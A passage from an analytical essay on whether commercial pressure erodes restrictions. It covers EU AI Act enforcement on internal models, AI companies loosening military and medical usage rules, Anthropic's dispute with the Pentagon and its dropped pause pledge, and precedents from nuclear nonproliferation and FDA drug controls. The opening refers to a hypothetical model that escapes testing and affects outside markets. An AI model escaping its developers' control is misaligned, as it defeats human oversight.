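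The incidents of 2026 made this a practical dispute. The Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that developers of advanced models must manage serious risks from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. In October its AI Office demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews). Barry Scannell, a lawyer quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), said the act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the act during testing but could do so if a model escaped and affected the European market.

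Scannell's reading of Article 2(8) is the plainer one, but there are ways to argue around it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes an argument that a model intended for the European market must comply from the start of its development, although regulators cannot enforce the rules until it launches. One of the OpenAI models in the disputed incidents went on public sale in July, giving regulators a firmer basis for acting. Another was never meant for release, and LawAI warns that an incident involving only such internal models might go unreported on some readings of the law. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, cautions companies against assuming that the law doesn't cover what they keep in-house.

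Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies as of 6 December. Formal proceedings could open that month or in January, and fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. If the Commission's view prevails, a company could lose the research exemption when its experiment affects outsiders, even if it never intended to sell the model. If Scannell's view prevails instead, a company that decides a model is too dangerous to sell could face fewer duties under the act than one that sells a safer model.

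## Company rules on military and medical uses

A company can release a model it has kept in its laboratory, or permit a use it has forbidden, whenever it likes. The fifth premise of the argument from commercial pressure is that gatekeepers gain from relaxing a restriction or face pressure to do so. This should be easiest to see in usage policies, because companies write their own. Military and medical uses are good tests because several AI companies once restricted both.

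### Three bans on military work

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept (2024) reported that week that OpenAI had removed "military and warfare". The new version barred customers from using the service to harm themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example.

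The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* reports that OpenAI said it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. More specifically, OpenAI told Verdict that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it was unclear whether the old ban allowed this. The objection is fair, since the ban was broad enough to cover an army's payroll, but OpenAI could have written an exception for such work instead of removing the whole category. Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* noted that the narrower rule could open up the lucrative defence market. In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

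Meta's policy for its Llama models forbids uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications", and espionage, as NDTV reports. In November 2024 Meta kept the ban but exempted American defence agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It reportedly extended the exemption to security agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (BOOM, *Meta Grants US Government Access to Llama AI, Contradicting Policy*). Meta's reasons, given by Clegg (2024) in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, were that responsible use of open models promotes global security and helps the United States in the AI race.

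Three days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers had adapted Llama for military use. The ban had therefore restrained Lockheed Martin but not people working for the Chinese army. This may be the best argument for the exception, although it does not show that military use had become safer. Lockheed Martin (2024) said it was using Llama to write code, analyse data and improve business processes. Meta gives Llama away, so it stood to gain mainly influence and goodwill.

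In 2018 Google faced an outcry over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google responded by letting the contract lapse and promising not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). It deleted the promise on 4 February 2025. The old version ruled out weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", while the new one offers "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025).

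Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance weeks after its chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). When a reporter asked about the change, a spokesperson referred to a blog post that said democracies should lead in AI development, according to Daily Sabah's *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance*. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million, and in December Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the military's new AI platform.

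Google's change is the clearest case of erosion, because the reason Google gave had nothing to do with whether AI weapons had become safer. OpenAI's change was partly justified, since some of the uses it had banned were never dangerous. The contracts themselves can't have tempted Google much. Even if it earned the whole $200 million in one year, that would be less than 0.1% of its parent company's 2024 revenue of $350 billion. More plausible motives are the hope of larger contracts, a desire for good relations with the government, and a sincere wish to arm democracies.

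### The two limits Anthropic kept

*Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* describes how Anthropic also offered its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies through government contractors in late 2024. By January 2026, its policy for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Two prohibitions remained, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

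Anthropic couldn't enforce these limits directly because it couldn't see what the military asked Claude or block a request. It would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak or a news report.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, he argued that AI can combine commercially available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. On weapons, he said current systems were "not reliable enough" to take people out of the decision, as quoted in Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No*. The weapons limit could justifiably be relaxed if the systems improve. The surveillance limit depends on Congress, because Anthropic complained that surveillance law had not caught up with the technology.

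In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop these two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. Under such a clause, an agency that can legally buy Americans' location data may also use an AI system to search it, even if the system's maker objects.

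Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and everyone affiliated with the department if it did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

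Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for the military. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March, but on 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him: "I think we are very close here".

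### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One law, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions under that law in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. She also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The Pentagon could still buy AI elsewhere.

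The other law, from 2018, is broader, and only the federal appeals court in Washington could hear the challenge. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court declined in April to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in wartime procurement. On 25 September it ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one.

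The majority's reasoning matters for any company that builds limits into a model. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model already in use. The majority in Washington replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military can't use old versions forever. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

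Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deceptive or subversive acts, and that a contractor openly enforcing its own terms commits neither. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, with one designation void and the other in force.

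### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said that its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, and that it would keep its own safety software running. A few days later, after criticism, it added more explicit wording on the surveillance of Americans. Amodei told his staff that these safeguards were "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge because Anthropic had just lost the business. Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work. Google reportedly signed a similar agreement in April.

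The Pentagon called Anthropic a danger but accepted a contract from OpenAI that seems to forbid much the same things. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI tied its limits to existing law and policy, which the government's lawyers interpret. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even where the law allowed the use. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department, and the dispute was about that veto at least as much as about surveillance or weapons.

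Replacing Claude took months. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that about 90% of the classified work had moved by September. Michael said that military users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He had a strong incentive to say so. But one official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, though the official partly blamed the limits of the government's platform. Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. With several suppliers, the Pentagon can now drop any one of them more easily.

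Anthropic therefore kept its restriction, contrary to the fifth premise. But the restriction no longer limits the customer it was written for, because the third premise, about rival suppliers, was true.

### What one large customer can do

Suppose a thousand hospitals each pay an AI company $100,000 a year for its model and dislike one of the company's rules. If one hospital leaves, the company loses 0.1% of that revenue and may not notice. The hospitals could put pressure on the company by acting together, but they would have to organise first, and they still couldn't stop anyone else from buying the model. The Pentagon is a single customer that can decide quickly, and the government it belongs to can punish a supplier as well as stop buying from it.

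In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was earning revenue at a rate of $14 billion a year, so the contract it risked by refusing was worth less than 1% of its revenue. An ordinary customer of that size would have had little influence. But Hegseth's order to contractors threatened much of Anthropic's other revenue, because many of the companies that buy Claude also sell to the military.

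The threat had some effect even though Judge Lin blocked that order within a month. According to her ruling, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. By April the Pentagon had cancelled its own contracts with Anthropic, as the appeals court noted in an order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

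Nobody has published a reliable total for what the refusal cost. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In the San Francisco case, however, Anthropic forecast a loss of "multiple billions" in 2026 if all the measures stood, which they did not. In the prospectus for its stock-market flotation, Anthropic warns investors that government actions could reduce revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

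The refusal also helped Anthropic. Claude overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app chart the day after the ban, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. Parts of the government kept working with the company, and a large customer is easier to defy when it still wants the product. In April officials discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model for cyber-defence, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began to deploy it.

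CCIA, a technology trade association, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. Judge Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. A start-up that depends on one government contract would probably never write restrictions on military use, so observers would not see any being weakened.

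### Disclaimers in medical answers

People began using chatbots for medical questions without anyone giving AI companies an ultimatum. Millions asked about rashes and test results, and the models answered regardless of the companies' terms.

Sonali Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured how often chatbots warn that they are not doctors, one visible sign of the old caution. They asked language models released between 2022 and 2025 to answer 500 medical questions about symptoms, emergencies, drug interactions, mental health and laboratory results. They also showed 1,500 medical images, divided equally between mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, to models that can interpret pictures. They counted an answer as containing a disclaimer only if it said that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice, so "see a doctor" was not enough.

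The share of answers to written questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to 0.97% for those from 2025. For images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The models were more likely to include a disclaimer for questions about mental health than for questions about emergencies or drug interactions, where a mistake can quickly be fatal.

Part of the fall may come from a change in the mix of companies, since the study included models from xAI and DeepSeek, neither of which existed in 2022. The results also don't show that anyone decided to remove the warnings. Training that rewards answers people like could have removed them unintentionally, since few people enjoy reading the same warning every time. When MIT Technology Review asked OpenAI whether it had deliberately reduced the warnings, the company declined to say and pointed to its terms of service.

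Those terms still contained the warning. In October 2025 OpenAI reworded its usage policy to forbid tailored medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Some news outlets reported that ChatGPT would stop answering health questions. OpenAI replied, correctly, that nothing had changed. The old policy had contained a similar rule, and ChatGPT had been answering health questions all along.

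### Health products and the regulator's line

In January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began openly selling products for medical use. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate part of ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and fitness apps. It said that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health. Four days later Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare, which helps hospitals and insurers with paperwork such as requests to approve a treatment. Anthropic also let American subscribers connect their own medical records.

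OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. This statement matters legally because, in American law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The maker may then have to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective. A 2016 law exempts software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. It also exempts some software that advises doctors, provided that the doctor can check the basis for the advice, but that exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients.

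The FDA loosened its guidance on both categories on 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI's launch. For example, a wristband that estimates blood pressure can now count as a wellness product if its maker sells it for general fitness and makes no claims about disease.

The line depends mainly on what the maker says the product is for, but a chatbot's users decide what to ask it. The same person may ask ChatGPT Health how to sleep better and, a minute later, whether chest pain could be a heart attack. A company therefore has a reason to state the restriction in its documents but not enforce it in its chatbot's answers, as with bans on legal advice. Medicine has long had a similar gap, since doctors may prescribe a drug for purposes its maker can't advertise, but in that case a doctor decides whether to prescribe the drug to the patient.

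### Did patients gain?

The best case for loosening the medical rules is that the models improved and people needed them. Someone who can't see a doctor for three weeks may be choosing between a chatbot and a search engine. A refusal or a standard warning does little to help that person, and people soon stop noticing a warning that appears on every answer.

There is evidence that the danger had fallen. In OpenAI's 2025 HealthBench tests, doctors could improve the answers its September 2024 models gave to health questions, but not those from its April 2025 models. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians who had an AI system checking their work made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without one. But OpenAI took part in both studies, and in the second a trained clinician made every decision.

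Results are less encouraging when patients use the models on their own. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Tested alone, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a group using their usual methods at home. The people using the models often left out important details or misunderstood the reply. Those models were from 2024, but Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health soon after its launch. In about half of the cases that doctors classed as emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the doctors did.

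The test for erosion gives different results for different changes. Helping clinicians looks like a justified relaxation, because the models had improved and a qualified person checked their advice. Letting patients use the models directly is harder to defend considering only the danger, though the benefit to people without a doctor may outweigh it. The disappearance of disclaimers is closest to erosion, because warnings were least common on some of the most dangerous questions and no company published an error rate at which it would stop giving them. A better model does need fewer warnings, and Sharma and colleagues found that models that read images more accurately tended to include fewer.

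### Anthropic's promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic dropped a separate unilateral commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023, the policy had committed the company to pause the training or release of more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. Many people had regarded this self-imposed capability restriction as the firmest promise in the industry.

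Anthropic's explanation was close to the third premise. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises regular public reports on risk, some with outside review, and says it would still delay a model if it believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

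The change was partly foreseeable, since an earlier version of the policy had said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without them. Publishing more about risk also improves oversight. But Anthropic argued that it would no longer help for Anthropic to stop alone, not that powerful models had become safer. By the usual test, the decision therefore counts as erosion, even if the argument is correct.

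In the same week, Anthropic kept two limits that put a contract worth less than 1% of its revenue at risk and dropped a promise to pause that could have halted its whole business. Money can't fully explain these choices, because Anthropic refused to drop the limits even when threatened with much larger losses. But the limits applied to a few uses by one customer, and Anthropic could keep building and selling better models while it defended them. A pause would have prevented that while its competitors continued.

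## Long-lasting restrictions on nuclear materials and medicines

When a country promises never to build nuclear weapons, its rivals may still build them, which is the same kind of risk that worried Anthropic about pausing alone. Most countries made that promise anyway and have kept it for decades. Some restrictions on dangerous medicines have also lasted for decades. Which of the five premises of the argument from commercial pressure was false in these cases?

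### Electricity without bombs

Reactors and nuclear bombs both release energy by splitting atoms of uranium or plutonium. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, lets its members use this energy for civilian purposes but bars most of them from making weapons. It recognises five nuclear powers that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They kept their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members accepted inspections and got access to civilian nuclear technology in return. About 190 states belong to the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

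Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, describe a bargain of this type as one in which a few states keep the technology, agree on norms for using it, and compensate the states that go without. Whether the bargain can work depends partly on whether other countries can benefit without receiving the most dangerous equipment.

Nuclear power largely meets this condition. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5%, while bombs typically use about 90%. Nobody can make a bomb from ordinary reactor fuel without enriching it much further. A country can also buy the fuel abroad instead of enriching its own uranium. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, and its four reactors now produce about a quarter of its electricity.

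An enrichment plant is much closer to a weapons plant. Its centrifuges, cylinders that spin very fast, separate the two main forms of uranium in many small steps, and the same machines can keep enriching it to 90%. The early steps take most of the work because there is so much unwanted uranium to remove. Enriching natural uranium to 4% takes roughly two-thirds of the work of reaching 90%, and enriching it to 20% takes about nine-tenths. A bomb can also be made from plutonium, which forms inside any uranium reactor. A reprocessing plant can extract it from the used fuel. The premise about shared capability is therefore true of enrichment and reprocessing plants but mostly false of the power stations that countries want.

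The NPT doesn't forbid enrichment. Governments have limited it mainly by refusing to sell the equipment, and occasionally by special agreement. In 2015 Iran agreed not to enrich uranium beyond 3.67% for fifteen years in return for relief from sanctions, but the deal failed for reasons that had little to do with commercial pressure. Iran kept to the limit until 2019, a year after President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal. By 2021 it was enriching to 60%, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its main enrichment plants.

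### Accounting for plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries don't divert civilian material to weapons. Each country declares what it has, and inspectors check the declaration much as auditors check a company's stock. For each plant and period, they calculate the material unaccounted for (M):

M = (opening stock + arrivals − departures) − closing stock

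With perfect measurements and no theft, M would be zero. The agency wants to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

Inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies at a power station, but at a reprocessing plant the plutonium flows through pipes as a liquid and must be measured. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure the flow to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals that show tampering, and frequent visits.

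Accounting for nuclear material can't reveal a plant that a country hasn't declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and test dust for traces of undeclared work, though countries can decline to sign it. Inspectors can warn other governments in time to respond, but they can't physically stop anyone from building a bomb. The agency wouldn't gain any sales by overlooking a breach.

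### India, Khan and the waiver

Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but no inspectors checked. In May 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from the reactor and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". That description was more plausible then than it is now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both studied using nuclear explosions for excavation. The promise proved worthless because India could decide for itself which uses were peaceful.

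The main supplier countries, which became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began meeting to agree on common rules. Commercial pressure was strong because France and West Germany were selling sensitive plants to win reactor orders. Under American pressure, France dropped plans to supply reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, but West Germany went ahead with a deal to supply enrichment technology to Brazil. From 1992 the group's members agreed to require every buyer of reactors and fuel, except the five recognised nuclear powers, to put all its nuclear sites under inspection.

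Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, bypassed the official suppliers. While working for a Dutch company in the 1970s, he obtained centrifuge designs, which he used to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using parts from workshops in several countries. For over a decade, customers refused by the official suppliers could buy from the network instead. In October 2003 American and European authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and the network collapsed within months.

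In September 2008 the suppliers made an exception for India. The United States wanted India as a partner, and American, French and Russian companies hoped to sell it reactors. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection and repeated its voluntary promise not to test, but it kept its weapons and the other eight reactors outside the system. The exception was closer to erosion than to justified relaxation, because India could now import fuel for its civilian reactors and save its own uranium for bombs, although inspectors would see more of its programme than before. Emery-Xu and colleagues identify both pressures involved, that companies want to sell to excluded countries and that powerful states make allowances for their friends. American companies gained little commercially and had not begun building any reactors in India fifteen years later.

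### Why there are only nine nuclear-armed states

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or 25 countries with nuclear weapons. Today nine countries have them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The restriction has worked far better than Kennedy feared, despite India's bomb, the Khan network and the waiver.

One common explanation is that bomb material is scarce and hard to make. This probably explains why terrorists have not built bombs and why some weaker states, such as Libya, tried and failed. It can't explain why Japan, which has tonnes of separated plutonium and excellent engineers, has no bomb. It also helps that reactors are hard to hide from satellites. Centrifuge plants are smaller, however, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that South Africa developed its weapons undetected.

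States' own interests explain more. The United States promised to defend Japan, West Germany and South Korea, which reduced their need for a bomb of their own and let Washington threaten to withdraw its protection. The fifth premise was mostly false, because the major powers were the strongest gatekeepers and the restriction protected their own advantage. They relaxed it for India when they thought they would gain more from an exception.

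Commercial pressure also stayed low because the permitted and excluded uses were so different. Nuclear weapons had enormous value to some governments but hardly any to the nuclear industry's customers, and a company that sells electricity earns nothing extra from a bomb. The industry therefore lobbied for reactor sales rather than for weapons. An AI company confined to entertainment has much more to gain from its excluded uses, because they include the most profitable civilian work.

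### What the great powers have not given up

The NPT mainly restricts states that don't have nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that there is no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

The obvious counterexamples are three arms treaties from the 1960s and 1970s. The major powers banned biological weapons in the 1970s, but they already had nuclear ones, and British officials had judged that germ weapons would add a "negligible additional deterrent effect". The ban had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. The 1967 treaty banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit, which neither superpower much wanted to do. In 1972 the superpowers also limited missile defences, which didn't work well at the time. The United States later withdrew from that treaty when the technology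 began to look useful.

Chemical weapons are a harder case. Under a convention that took effect in 1997, the major powers accepted inspections and agreed to destroy their stocks, which the United States finished doing in 2023. Armies with modern explosives and aircraft had little need for poison gas, so the case fits the claim. But almost any successful ban would fit it, because one can nearly always find a substitute afterward. "Ready substitute" needs a definition that people can apply before they know whether a treaty succeeded.

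Even so, the pattern is discouraging for anyone who wants the leading military powers to restrict their own AI use. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" of Claude is what one would expect from a government that sees no substitute. There is much better precedent for those powers imposing restrictions on everyone else, though Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that such restrictions could work if ordinary businesses needed the same chips as the most dangerous systems.

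### Prescribing outside the approved use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied three very different restrictions to products that all reach patients through doctors and pharmacists. The loosest applies to most medicines. A company must show the FDA that a drug is safe and effective for a particular use, and may promote it only for that use. Doctors can prescribe it for any other use, which is known as off-label use. They may do this because the approved drugs have failed or would interact badly with a patient's other medicines (Dartmouth, 2006).

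In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006), Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford measured how often doctors prescribed drugs off-label. They used a 2001 national survey of doctors to compare diagnoses with the approved uses of 160 common drugs. About 21% of uses were off-label, and 73% of those had little or no scientific support, so about 15% of all uses lacked good evidence. For gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, 83% of use was off-label.

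No rule forbids off-label prescribing, so it isn't leakage, but it shows how little a restriction on the seller achieves when buyers can do as they like. A company also has less reason to pay for a trial of a new use if doctors already prescribe the drug for it. The ban on promotion is meant to restore that reason by stopping the company from advertising the use until it has the evidence.

Companies often broke the ban on off-label promotion. In 2012 the British company GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion, then the largest health-fraud settlement in American history. According to the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*, the company had promoted the antidepressant Paxil for children, a use the FDA had never approved, and helped publish an article that misreported a failed trial as a success. It had also promoted another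 antidepressant, Wellbutrin, for weight loss and paid doctors to attend meetings at resorts. About $1.8 billion was for off-label promotion and payments to doctors, and the rest was for withholding or misrepresenting safety data and for false pricing. According to *GlaxoSmithKline is fined record $3bn in US* (2012), Abbott Laboratories had paid $1.6 billion two months earlier over its marketing of an epilepsy drug.

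The settlement also required GlaxoSmithKline to stop basing its sales staff's pay on local sales targets, and it allowed the company to take back bonuses from executives whose staff seriously misbehaved. These terms may have done more than the fine, which shareholders paid years after the sales.

### The right to talk about it

The ban on promotion then came into conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. Alfred Caronia, a sales representative, had promoted the sleep-disorder drug Xyrem for unapproved uses, and a jury convicted him of a crime. In December 2012 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, overturned the conviction. According to its *Caronia* opinion, the government had prosecuted him for his words alone, without arguing that they were false.

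The judges ruled this way mainly because the use itself was legal. Doctors could prescribe Xyrem off-label and professors could recommend it, so the judges reasoned that silencing only the manufacturer did little to protect patients and kept useful information from doctors. Brownlee, Taylor and Gould's *Second Circuit Vacates Misbranding Conviction for Pharmaceutical Representative on First Amendment Grounds* (2012) summarises the ruling as barring prosecution for speech that promotes a lawful off-label use. False or misleading promotion remained illegal, so the ruling wouldn't have protected what GlaxoSmithKline was accused of doing with Paxil.

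The FDA has since become more permissive of such speech. Under its January 2025 guidance, companies can send doctors certain scientific information about unapproved uses of a drug, and the agency will not treat that alone as evidence that they intend to sell the drug for those uses.

A government that let people use AI for legal advice but barred companies from advertising it would face the same objection. A ban on providing the advice would be less open to it, because the activity itself would be illegal.

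### Thalidomide returns

Thalidomide is the best-known case of a dangerous medicine that returned to use under strict control. Around 1960, women in many countries took it for morning sickness, and thousands of their babies were born with missing or shortened limbs. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that its maker, Celgene, ran a registry called S.T.E.P.S.

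Every doctor, pharmacist and patient had to enrol. A sexually active woman who could become pregnant had to use two methods of birth control and have a negative pregnancy test within 24 hours before starting treatment. She then had to take a test every week for four weeks and generally every four weeks after that, according to Celgene's registry document. AI companies that check users' identities control access in a similar way.

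*Thalidomide use in the US* (2006) reports on the first six years. About 124,000 patients enrolled, including about 6,000 women who could become pregnant. Of 72 positive pregnancy tests, 69 were false positives. One woman became pregnant while taking the drug and miscarried, and two were already pregnant before they received it.

The registry did not confine thalidomide to leprosy, and wasn't meant to. Cancer accounted for over 88% of use from mid-2001 to the end of 2004. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that the drug earned Celgene more than $100 million a year. A former sales manager accused the company of illegally promoting it for cancer. According to the Justice Department's *Celgene Agrees to Pay $280 Million to Resolve Fraud Allegations*, Celgene paid that amount in 2017 to settle her claims about thalidomide and a related drug, without admitting liability. The settlement was less than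 three years of thalidomide sales. Many of the doctors who prescribed thalidomide for cancer had been right about it, however. According to Celgene (2017), the FDA approved it in 2006 for newly diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

The safety rules survived because they still allowed the most profitable use. Celgene could sell thalidomide to almost any cancer patient who enrolled, so it had little to gain by evading the registry and would have risked losing the right to sell the drug if babies had been harmed. The registry may even have helped Celgene commercially. Mylan, a generic drug maker, sued Celgene in 2014, alleging that it used the safety programme as an excuse to withhold samples Mylan needed for testing.

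### Isotretinoin and the acne patients

Isotretinoin, first sold in 1982 as Accutane, clears severe acne but also causes serious birth defects. It reached far more young women than thalidomide did. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* (Abroms, Maibach and colleagues, 2006) describes the attempts to control it.

The manufacturer began with warnings. In 1988 it added consent forms, a pregnancy test and two methods of birth control, which it called requirements but didn't enforce. Nearly all the women in one survey remembered being told not to become pregnant, but 36% hadn't had a pregnancy test before treatment. From 2002 doctors had to put a yellow sticker on each prescription to confirm that the patient qualified. About a third of the women at risk still didn't get both of the pregnancy tests then required, and the pregnancy rate hardly changed.

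The iPLEDGE programme became mandatory in March 2006. Doctors, patients, pharmacies and wholesalers had to register in one database, and a pharmacist could supply isotretinoin only if the database showed that the month's requirements had been met. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* (2025) gives pregnancy rates under this system, and *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* gives rates for Canada, where the programme is voluntary.

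| Drug and programme | Pharmacist must check? | Pregnancies |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, US, 1998–2004 | Yes | 1 during treatment among about 6,000 women |
| Isotretinoin, US, 1988–2001 | No | 3.4, later 2.8, per 1,000 courses |
| Isotretinoin, US, 2002–2005 | Sticker only | Not substantially lower |
| Isotretinoin, US, from 2006 | Yes | 6.5 per 1,000 in the first year, then 3 to 5 |
| Isotretinoin, Canada | No | 3.1 to 6.2 per 1,000 users |

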